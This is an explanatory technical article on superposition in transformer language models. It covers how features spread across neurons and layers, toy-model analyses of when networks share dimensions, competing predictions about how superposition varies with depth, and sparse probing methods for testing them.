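# Superposition and the spread of concepts across units and layers in transformers

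## Neurons, directions and layers in a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and revises that list through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers study which of these numbers carry which properties of the text. Some properties are easy to find because a single hidden unit tracks them. For example, a unit may take a high value on every newline and stay near zero elsewhere. For other properties, researchers find no such unit and have to combine the values of many units to recover them. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by letting their representations overlap slightly.

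*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a pattern that combines three claims. Token-level features, which depend only on the current token (it is a digit, it is a newline), sit on single units. Abstract concepts, which depend on context or on meaning across tokens (a clause ends here, the passage is in French), spread over many units. This spread grows from the early layers to the late ones. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, abstract concepts might occupy many units to the same extent at every depth. Oskin also identifies the pattern with superposition, which is a claim about its cause and needs separate evidence, since a concept can spread over many units even in a layer with enough units to give every concept its own.

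The observation comes from an unusual model. Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, built its hidden units as logical operations and added training penalties that push each unit towards a clear yes or no. Oskin thinks an ordinary transformer plausibly shares the structure. Checking this requires knowing what a unit of an ordinary transformer is and what it would mean for a concept to spread over several units.

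### The path of a token

The model first converts each token into a vector. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer then makes two additions to it. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward sublayer, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the residual stream after layer $i$ is

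$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the feed-forward output. Since layers only add, whatever an early layer contributed stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score for each entry in the vocabulary.

A token-level feature is available from the start, while an abstract concept needs at least one attention step before any feed-forward layer can compute it. For example, the word "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank loan", and only attention can bring information about "river" to its position.

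### What one neuron does

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied, and most work on single units concerns them. Leaving out bias terms, an older-style layer computes

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after a normalization step that rescales it, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. $\sigma$ is typically GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. A neuron is one coordinate of $h$ after the nonlinearity. By this definition, the smallest model in Gurnee and colleagues' study, with 70 million parameters, has about 12,000 neurons, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, has about 524,000.

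Writing the second multiplication column by column shows what a neuron contributes:

$$m = \sum_j h_j\, w_{\text{out},j}$$

The vector $w_{\text{out},j}$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ and is fixed after training. Neuron $j$ therefore always adds a scalar multiple of this vector to the residual stream, and the input determines only the scalar.

Most current models use a gated version of the layer. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write out the common form, SwiGLU, which the Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen models use. Each neuron has two input vectors instead of one:

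$$h_j = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},j}\cdot x)\;(w_{\text{in},j}\cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The output step stays the same, but the activation can now be strongly negative or strongly positive. Suppose the gate product is 3, so Swish gives about 2.86. The neuron then adds 5.7 times its output vector if the input product is 2, and subtracts the same amount if it is −2. If the gate product is −1, Swish gives about −0.27, so the same two input products give activations with the opposite signs, −0.54 and 0.54. A GELU neuron's activation, by contrast, never falls below about −0.17.

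There are thus four combinations of signs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, reports that they sometimes have quite different functions. Some researchers therefore treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. Which pole is called positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in},j}$ and $w_{\text{out},j}$ leaves the neuron's effect unchanged.

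Oskin's set-operator units replace $h$ with the entry-by-entry products $A \odot B$ ("A and B") and $A \odot (1-B)$ ("A and not B"), where $A$ and $B$ are vectors the layer computes, with entries between 0 and 1. An output matrix then works as before, so each unit also adds a multiple of one fixed vector, but the multiple always lies between 0 and 1.

### Why neurons have preferred axes

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) models a feature as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A feature "sits on" a neuron if its direction lies along that neuron's coordinate axis. Whether a feature sits on a neuron is only worth asking when something about the network makes the axes different from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call this a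 privileged basis.

The residual stream gives no such reason. Take any rotation $Q$, that is, a matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$. Replace $x$ with $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. Then

$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q x = W_{\text{in}}x$$

so every neuron has exactly the activation it had before. The layer's output becomes $Qm$, and the new residual stream is $Qx + Qm = Q(x+m)$, the old one rotated. Do the same to the attention, embedding and unembedding matrices, and every coordinate of the residual stream has changed while the model's predictions have not. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, states this as a theorem, and *QuaRot* (2024) applies it to gated layers.

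RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation preserves, and one can move its per-coordinate scales into the next weight matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out the direction whose entries are all equal, but rewriting the network in an equivalent form removes the problem.

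The argument fails inside the feed-forward layer, because the nonlinearity treats each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU, the simplest nonlinearity, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns the hidden values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Reordering the neurons is safe, however, because an elementwise function commutes with permutations. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this fact. Individual neurons are therefore real parts of the computation in a way that residual coordinates are not. Training also somewhat favors aligning features with neurons, since two features that share a neuron pass through the same nonlinearity and can interfere with each other.

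None of this guarantees alignment, but the axes seem to matter in practice. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of coordinates that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They needed about 100 times fewer coordinates of $h$ than of $m$, although $m$ is only a linear function of $h$.

The residual stream of a trained model is less uniform than the symmetry suggests. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a trained 200-million-parameter model and found that its loss barely changed, as the algebra predicts. But in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates reached extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed these values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales the update for each weight separately.

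Later work supports the view that these outliers come from training, but not that Adam is their only cause. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, changed the training algorithm, the normalization and the handling of embeddings together. Excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is 0 for a normal distribution, fell from 1,818.56 to 0.04. Changing the algorithm alone did not achieve this. A residual coordinate can therefore stand out as a side effect of training, so its extreme values are weak evidence that it is a feature.

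### One feature on four neurons

A hypothetical layer has four neurons and a feature, "the passage is French", which is either present (1) or absent (0). The passage also varies in whether it is a legal text, a question or verse. The table gives the activations of the four neurons under three possible codes.

| Passage | Local | Redundant | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, nothing else | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
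| French legal text | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| English legal text | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| English question | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| English verse | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

In the local code, neuron 1 equals the feature, so the other neurons aren't needed to detect French. In the redundant code, every neuron is a full copy of the feature. The layer could still detect French if any three neurons failed, but it has no neuron left for legal texts, questions or verse.

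In the distributed code, no single neuron distinguishes French from English. Neuron 1 has the value 1 on both plain French and an English legal text, and neuron 3 has the value 1 on both plain French and an English question. But the average of all four neurons is exactly 1 in both French rows and 0 in the English rows.

In the first row, plain French, the redundant and distributed codes produce identical activations. They differ only on the other passages, so counting the neurons that respond to a concept cannot show whether the concept is distributed across them or repeated in each. Distribution is also a matter of degree. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a distributed feature may use two to five neurons, a tenth to a fifth of the layer, or the whole layer.

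### Polysemanticity, distribution and superposition

An appendix to the same paper distinguishes polysemanticity, distribution and superposition, which researchers often confuse. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. A feature is distributed if its direction combines several neurons. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Studying a single neuron can show that it is polysemantic, and studying a single feature can show that it is distributed, but a conclusive case for superposition requires finding more features than neurons.

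A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons has one subject, cutlery, but nobody has a formal test for when several triggers share a meaning, so some triggers may only appear unrelated. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, that such responses can turn out to share a regularity once one understands the computation they serve. They prefer to describe neurons by their role in that computation.

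Features can be distributed across neurons without superposition. In a layer with two neurons, for example, French could have the direction (0.71, 0.71) and legal text the direction (0.71, −0.71), which is a local code rotated by 45 degrees. A French passage then gives activations (0.71, 0.71), an English legal text (0.71, −0.71), and a French legal text (1.41, 0). Both neurons are polysemantic and both features are distributed, but there is no superposition because the two features fit at right angles in two dimensions. They therefore don't interfere with each other, and multiplying the sum of the activations by 0.71 recovers French exactly, apart from rounding, whether or not the passage is a legal text.

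Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so adding a third feature causes interference. If the directions are spaced evenly, at 120 degrees, each feature produces a false reading of −0.5 on the other two. Representing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. A nonlinearity that discards negative values can remove the error as long as the features rarely occur together.

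Superposition can also occur without distribution. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons, each of which responds to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer encodes 200 features, each on a single neuron, and later layers can distinguish a neuron's two meanings if the residual stream already indicates which kind of text it is. So finding out whether abstract concepts are on single neurons or spread across many would not establish whether the model uses superposition.

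No one has a complete list of the features in a large model, and arguments that superposition occurs among neurons tend to be indirect. Gurnee and colleagues reason, for instance, that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons, of which there are roughly 5 million. They also distinguish storing features in superposition from computing them in superposition. Storage can occur in the residual stream, where the model packs features it has already computed into fewer dimensions for later use. Computation can occur among neurons, where each neuron helps compute many features at once and the nonlinearity adds interference that researchers understand less well.

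"Distributed" also has an older, broader sense. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets aside the merely rotated code as trivial and divides the rest into superposition and composition. In a compositional code, a red square activates one neuron for red and another for square, so the object involves two neurons even though each feature is local. Whether an abstract concept counts as distributed can thus depend on whether one treats it as a single feature or as several simpler ones that occur together.

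### Sparse autoencoders

To find feature directions that do not follow the axes, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network, on a model's activations. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector of feature strengths, $f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. It then reconstructs $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry of $f$, which together form a dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few nonzero entries, so each activation is described by a small part of the dictionary. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used as a comparison have eight times as many entries as the vectors they reconstruct. The method needs no preferred axes, so it works on the residual stream as well as on neurons. However, one dictionary entry may combine any number of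 neurons, so a concept with a single entry can still be widely distributed in the layer. SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained, a larger dictionary may split one concept into several entries, and a specific entry can activate in place of a more general one that also applies.

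## What superposition theory predicts about depth

The standard account of when superposition helps a network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial features. These networks have a single hidden layer, so predicting anything about depth requires extra assumptions about how a transformer's features change from layer to layer. Two plausible sets of assumptions lead to opposite predictions.

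### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each feature is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses the list into $d$ numbers, where $d$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. The network stores the feature along this direction and reads it back along the same one. Training minimizes the weighted squared error

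$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. In a language model, an important feature would be one that greatly improves next-token prediction. The bias $b$ has two uses. It lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not store, and a slightly negative bias removes small false readings of the features it does store.

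The network can ignore a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or make it share dimensions with others. Without the ReLU, it would store the $d$ most important features without overlap and drop the rest, because any overlap between directions would add more error than it removed. The ReLU makes some overlaps harmless. If only feature $i$ is active, output $j$ receives $W_j \cdot W_i\, x_i + b_j$, and the ReLU correctly turns a negative value into zero. Features whose directions point away from each other therefore interfere only when both are active, which is rare if $p$ is small.

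Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

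The smallest case can be worked out by hand. Two equally important features have one dimension between them. One option is to store them in opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$, with zero bias. The hidden value is then $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active and $x_1$ is larger, the first output is too small by $x_2$, and the second is 0 instead of $x_2$. Each output is thus wrong by the smaller of the two values. For two independent uniform values, the average square of the smaller one is

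$$\int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{2}{4} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

There are two outputs, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so sharing costs $2 \cdot p^2/6 = p^2/3$.

The other option is to keep one feature exactly and always output the mean of the other, $p/2$. The expected squared error is then the variance of the missing feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$. No linear code does better, because the features are independent with equal variance and one dimension can capture only half of the total variance.

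Sharing wins if

$$\frac{p^2}{3} < \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

| | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0.0033 | 0.333 |
| One feature kept | 0.0308 | 0.083 |

When the features are always active, sharing causes four times as much loss as dropping one. When they are active a tenth of the time, dropping one causes about nine times as much loss as sharing. If the features are active a fraction $p$ of the time, the loss from dropping divided by the loss from sharing is $1/p - 3/4$, so the advantage of sharing grows roughly in proportion to rarity.

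Whether sharing is better also depends on the features' importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I \le 1$, sharing gives a loss of $(1+I)\,p^2/6$ and dropping the second gives a loss of $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Sharing gives the lower loss only when $p < 4I/(2+5I)$. This threshold is 0.57 when the features are equally important and 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important as the first. A less important feature therefore has to be rarer before representing it is worth the interference it causes.

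The value 4/7 is specific to this setup. A small positive bias slightly reduces the expected loss from sharing, which moves the crossover a little higher. The distribution of feature values affects the crossover more. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same case with features that are only on or off. Sharing then has an expected loss of $2p^2$, which is lower than the loss from dropping a feature when $p < 1/2$, if the network always outputs 0 for the dropped feature. If the network outputs the feature's mean instead, the crossover falls to 1/3.

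Shi and colleagues also show that the best linear readout of $h$ explains only half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the next ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

### The phase change

To map these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying $p$ from 1 to 0.01 and the relative importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10. They trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the one with the highest loss. The networks either left out the second feature, stored it alone or stored it opposite the first, and the boundaries between these outcomes were fairly sharp. The hand calculation explains this, because the loss of each code changes smoothly with $p$, but the code with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues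 call this abrupt change a phase change.

A fourth outcome is that the network averages two features. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version without biases exactly and found that common, important features can both take the direction $1/\sqrt{2}$, which makes each output the average of the two. The loss is then exactly $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as when a network keeps one feature and outputs the mean of the other. Without a bias the network cannot output that mean, so keeping one feature gives a loss of $p/3$ and averaging gives a lower loss.

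A larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, is more relevant to depth. The total number of features hardly mattered, provided that it was much larger than the number of dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored. The number of features stored per dimension therefore depended on how rare the features were. Over a wide range of rarity, the network stored two per dimension, as opposite pairs. Adding more features of the same rarity to such a layer would not make it more superposed. This changes once the network has room for every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that as a toy network widens, it stores more and more features until it undergoes a transition to storing all of them.

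### Neurons with a nonlinearity

The hidden values in this toy model can be rotated without changing the outputs, so they resemble the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gives it preferred axes:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

They trained this version on ten features of decreasing importance with five neurons, and examined the best of 1,000 networks for each frequency of feature activity. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. Between about 20% and 50%, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. At 4% or less, each feature had its own pair of neurons, which used all ten possible pairs.

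In this network, making features rarer increased superposition and moved features from one neuron to two. But at 12%, important features used more neurons than unimportant ones. One neuron separated the two groups, and each important feature then used two of three further neurons, while each unimportant one used a single neuron. The network therefore does not necessarily have less room for a feature that uses more neurons.

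A weakness of this version is that reproducing the input doesn't require a hidden nonlinearity. If given a hidden bias, the network shifts its neurons into the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Elhage and colleagues then chose a task that does require one, computing the absolute value of each feature, with feature values now between −1 and 1. The exact solution uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. They gave the network 100 features of decreasing importance and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. When features were active 30% of the time or more, each neuron responded to one feature. At 3%, a few neurons responded to many unimportant features, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic.

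In these networks, neurons shared between features can still give usable results. In one pattern, a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If A is 1, the neuron has the value 2 and adds 1 to A's output, which is correct, but it also adds 4 to B's output. If B is −1, the neuron has the value ½ and adds 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. Nearly all the interference runs from A to B. Whenever A would disturb B's output, a second neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU removes the error by setting the negative value to zero.

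### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

Many abstract concepts combine simpler ones. The simplest combination is AND, as in "the passage is French and it is a legal text". One neuron can compute the AND of two on/off features exactly, because $\text{ReLU}(x_k + x_l - 1)$ is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. If every pair needed its own neuron, 10,000 features would require about 50 million neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that far fewer are enough if only a few features are active at once.

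In this construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with weight 1 on each and a bias of −1. Its activation is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. To read off the AND of two features, one averages the activations of all the neurons that take both as input.

Suppose a layer has 100,000 neurons, and each reads any given feature with probability 0.02. Any two features then share about $0.02^2 \times 100{,}000 = 40$ neurons. If only those two features are on, all 40 neurons have the value 1, and so does their average. Three other active features would each add about 0.02, raising the average to about 1.06. With the same three others active, the average is about 0.06 if only one of the two features is on and close to 0.001 if neither is. A threshold at 0.5 easily separates the cases where both features are on from the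 rest.

The total number of features does not appear in this calculation. It matters only because a layer with more features must be somewhat wider to prevent some sets of them from sharing too many neurons by chance. With 10,000 features, each neuron in the example reads about 200 of them and takes part in almost 20,000 different ANDs. A single neuron therefore gives little information about which pair is active, but the average of 40 neurons identifies it, so in this case superposition does cause a distributed representation.

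For $n$ features and a maximum error $\varepsilon$, the required width grows as a power of $\log n$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$, if each feature has its own input coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, as they would be in a crowded residual stream, the width grows as $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives the larger $n^{2/3}$ for this case.) Errors would accumulate over several layers, so for deep circuits Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that reduce the error in the encoding. A network of width $d$ can then emulate a circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ on nearly all allowed inputs.

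These results concern very large $n$ and assume that features are on or off, with at most a fixed number $s$ active at once. When inputs have their own coordinates, the logarithmic factor is a logarithm raised to the eighth power, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. That is less than the 500 billion possible pairs of features, but far more neurons than any real layer has. Hänni and colleagues leave open whether a significant fraction of real features are sparse, and acknowledge that their whole way of looking at the computation may be "thoroughly confused".

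A sufficiently wide layer with random weights provably makes every AND readable. A probe can therefore find a combination that the network never uses, so the number of concepts readable in a layer can exceed the number it has learned to compute.

### Later limits and objections

For a fixed number of active features, a layer of width $d$ can store a number of features that grows exponentially with $d$. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that a network can compute far fewer features than it can store. As Shi and colleagues state the result, an architecture with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that can be set up to compute any ordered list of ANDs from a large family can handle at most about $d^2/\log d$ of them. Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to this limit. The limit applies to architectures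 that can be set up for any such list, so a network specialized for one fixed set of ANDs can exceed it.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) associates Adler and Shavit's near-quadratic capacity with thresholding after each stage. It contrasts this with the $d^{1.5}$ capacity of Hänni and colleagues, who tolerate small errors and correct them. Shi and colleagues doubt that exactness explains the difference in capacity. Any readout with an error below ½ also becomes exact after thresholding, and the two results concern different tasks.

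For linear readouts, the required width depends much more on the number of features active at once than on the total number. According to Garg and colleagues' *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the width grows with the logarithm of the total but almost with the square of the number active together. Going from 10,000 possible features to 100 million roughly doubles the required width if the number of active features stays fixed, whereas doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it. If each feature instead keeps the same probability of being active, adding features also makes more of them active at once, and the number that fit no longer grows exponentially with width.

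These constructions don't show that training finds such codes. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied one-layer networks trained on the all-pairs AND task and describes their circuits as dense, whereas each neuron in Hänni and colleagues' construction reads only a small part of the input. A related dispute concerns networks with 50 neurons trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2025) found that such a network did better than the obvious solution of handling 50 features and ignoring the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then traced the advantage to the experiment's fixed random embedding, which mixed the features and so changed the target, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

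The choice of loss also mattered. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) used a clean version of the task. Under squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. Under fourth-power error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features. Features did share neurons under squared error in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks, so the loss alone does not determine whether sharing occurs. Language models are trained to minimize a different loss, the error in their next-token probabilities, and results from the toy tasks may not apply to them.

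### Two opposite predictions

None of these results includes depth. They relate superposition to a layer's width and to the number, rarity and importance of its features, and to how many are active together. The feed-forward layers of a transformer usually all have the same width, so any difference between early and late layers has to come from the features. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than the features it is supposed to output. When widths are equal, a prediction about depth based on this definition depends on how the number of output features changes from layer to layer.

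One argument is that superposition grows with depth, because early layers compute simple features and later layers combine them. A thousand features have 499,500 possible pairs, and the combinations are rarer than their parts. If two independent features are each active on a tenth of tokens, their AND is active on a hundredth, and an AND of four such features is active on one token in 10,000. In the two-feature case, dropping a feature increases the loss about nine times as much as sharing does at $p = 0.1$, and almost 10,000 times as much at $p = 0.0001$. If abstract concepts are rare combinations of simpler features, late layers should have the most superposition. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a larger fraction of polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Elhage and colleagues give a similar explanation for this, that the features in later layers, such as floppy ears, are rarer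 in images than early ones, such as edges.

The opposite argument is that the first layers should be the most superposed if they combine and disambiguate tokens. The model often has to do this before it can do anything else with the tokens. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that "die" has different meanings in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Names and words split over several tokens add many more features of this kind. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences. If only one in 10,000 of these were a word, name or fixed phrase, the model would have 250,000 features to detect, about 20 times the number of neurons in all the layers of the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Most of these features would be very rare. Later layers could then work with a smaller set of meanings. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in the first feed-forward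 layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, which they also consider a success for the theory.

The same theory therefore accounts for both a rise with depth in an image model and an extreme at the very start of a language model. In each case, the assumption about which features are rare came after the observation. The theory can be fitted to later findings in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues used probes and found signs of superposition in early layers, while Oskin reported that abstract concepts spread over more units in late layers.

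Both arguments have gaps. A large number of possible combinations is not enough to increase superposition, because in the 400-feature experiment only rarity mattered once features far outnumbered dimensions. Rarity also reduces the benefit of storing a feature, which is about $I\,p/3$ for small $p$ in the two-feature case. A late layer might never compute most combinations. Those it does compute may interfere more, because ten active features form 45 pairs and linear readouts are especially sensitive to the number of features active at once. The argument for early layers assumes that the model finishes processing words early and that later layers don't handle a comparable number of rare facts or topics.

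The prediction can also differ between the residual stream and the neurons. The outputs of early layers remain in the residual stream, so features could accumulate there with depth even if every feed-forward layer computed the same number of new ones.

### What a test would have to measure

To test either prediction, researchers would need to estimate each layer's features without using the spread or polysemanticity they want to explain. Otherwise the reasoning would be circular, because they would infer many features from polysemantic neurons and then use those features to explain why the neurons are polysemantic.

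The most basic quantity is the number of features a layer computes and uses, and sparse autoencoders give one estimate of it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) applied them to Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In the feed-forward layer labelled MLP 1, 21,000 dictionary entries were active at some point, but a measure that gives less weight to rare entries gave 5,600 effective features. Across the model, the effective number grew in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and rose again before a final consolidation. Neither simple prediction describes this pattern. However, the measure discounts rare features, for which superposition should be most useful.

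Dictionary size can also distort comparisons between layers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that rarer concepts need a larger dictionary to get their own entry. If one layer has rarer concepts than another, a dictionary of the same size will miss more of that layer's concepts. To compare layers, researchers would have to increase the dictionary size until the ordering of the layers stopped changing, and then remove features to check that the model uses them.

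Rarity and importance need their own measurements. Researchers can label a concept in text and count how often it occurs without examining neurons. They also need to know how many concepts are active on the same token, since this number can differ greatly between two layers with equally rare features. They could estimate a feature's importance by removing it from one layer and measuring the increase in loss, although later layers may compensate. Elhage and colleagues listed estimating rarity and importance curves for real models as an open problem, and suggested inferring them from models of different sizes.

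*The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are compatible with a width far below the number of features, so even a reliable count of more features than neurons would not identify the mechanism. It also warns against relying on average error rates, because a layer with enough outputs can get fewer than one in $10^{21}$ of them wrong on average and still make a mistake on most inputs. A claim that a layer computes in superposition should therefore specify which features it recovers, on which inputs and with what error.

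The theory also predicts, without any assumption about depth, that rarer features within a single layer should overlap more with other features than common features of similar importance do. Testing this would require measuring the overlap between feature directions rather than counting the neurons each feature uses, because in the five-neuron network important features sometimes used more neurons than unimportant ones. If the prediction held, researchers could use the feature frequencies measured in each layer to predict which layers are most superposed before measuring the overlap there.

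## Testing whether one neuron detects a concept as well as many do

Researchers can estimate how widely a layer spreads a concept by finding out how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect it. They use the word "probe" for a classifier trained on a model's activations. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use at most $k$ neurons. It predicts that the concept is present if

$$b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j h_j > 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

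where $S$ is the chosen set of neurons and training sets the bias $b$ and the weights $w_j$. If ordinary transformers follow Oskin's pattern, digits and newlines should need about one neuron at any depth. Abstract concepts should need more, and the number should rise from early layers to late ones.

### The procedure

The test starts with a list of concepts that range from surface features of the text to its meaning. The list might include digits, newlines, multi-token terms such as "social security", grammatical roles, and properties of a whole passage, such as its language. It needs several concepts of each kind, because concepts of the same kind can differ a lot.

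The next step is to label tokens as positive or negative examples of the concept. The choice of negatives partly determines what the probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If every example is a person's name, a neuron that responds to political content in general could be mistaken for a politician neuron. If the negatives are random tokens, few of them are people, so a neuron that responds to people in general could be mistaken for one.

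Concepts should also be equally common in their datasets, because the usual score, F1, depends on how common a concept is. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) and recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags). If a fraction $p$ of the tokens have the concept, a useless probe that flags every token has precision $p$ and recall 1, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.20 for $p = 0.11$ and 0.67 for $p = 0.5$. In Gurnee and colleagues' datasets, $p$ ranges from 0.11 for languages to 0.5 for a person's sex, so raw scores from different categories are hard to compare.

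Researchers then choose which neurons the probe will use. A layer with 4,096 neurons has about 12 trillion subsets of four, too many to test, so they usually rank the neurons and take the top $k$. The simplest method ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs with and without the concept. This ranking can miss useful neurons. Suppose neuron 1 adds up evidence for French and for legal text, while neuron 2 responds only to legal text. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 detects French exactly. But if legal texts are equally common in French and English, neuron 2 has the same average activation for both languages, so it ranks near the bottom. The test then overstates the number of neurons required.

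Another way to rank neurons is to fit a probe to all of them, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and sort them by weight. Averaged over models and features, Gurnee and colleagues found that ranking by difference in means did slightly better for selecting one neuron (F1 of 0.832 against 0.818), while ranking by weight did better for selecting eight (0.906 against 0.890). *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found the reverse: ranking by weight did better for small numbers of neurons, and the difference in means generally became better between 5 and 10. Since neither ranking is always better, a difference between layers is more convincing if it appears with both.

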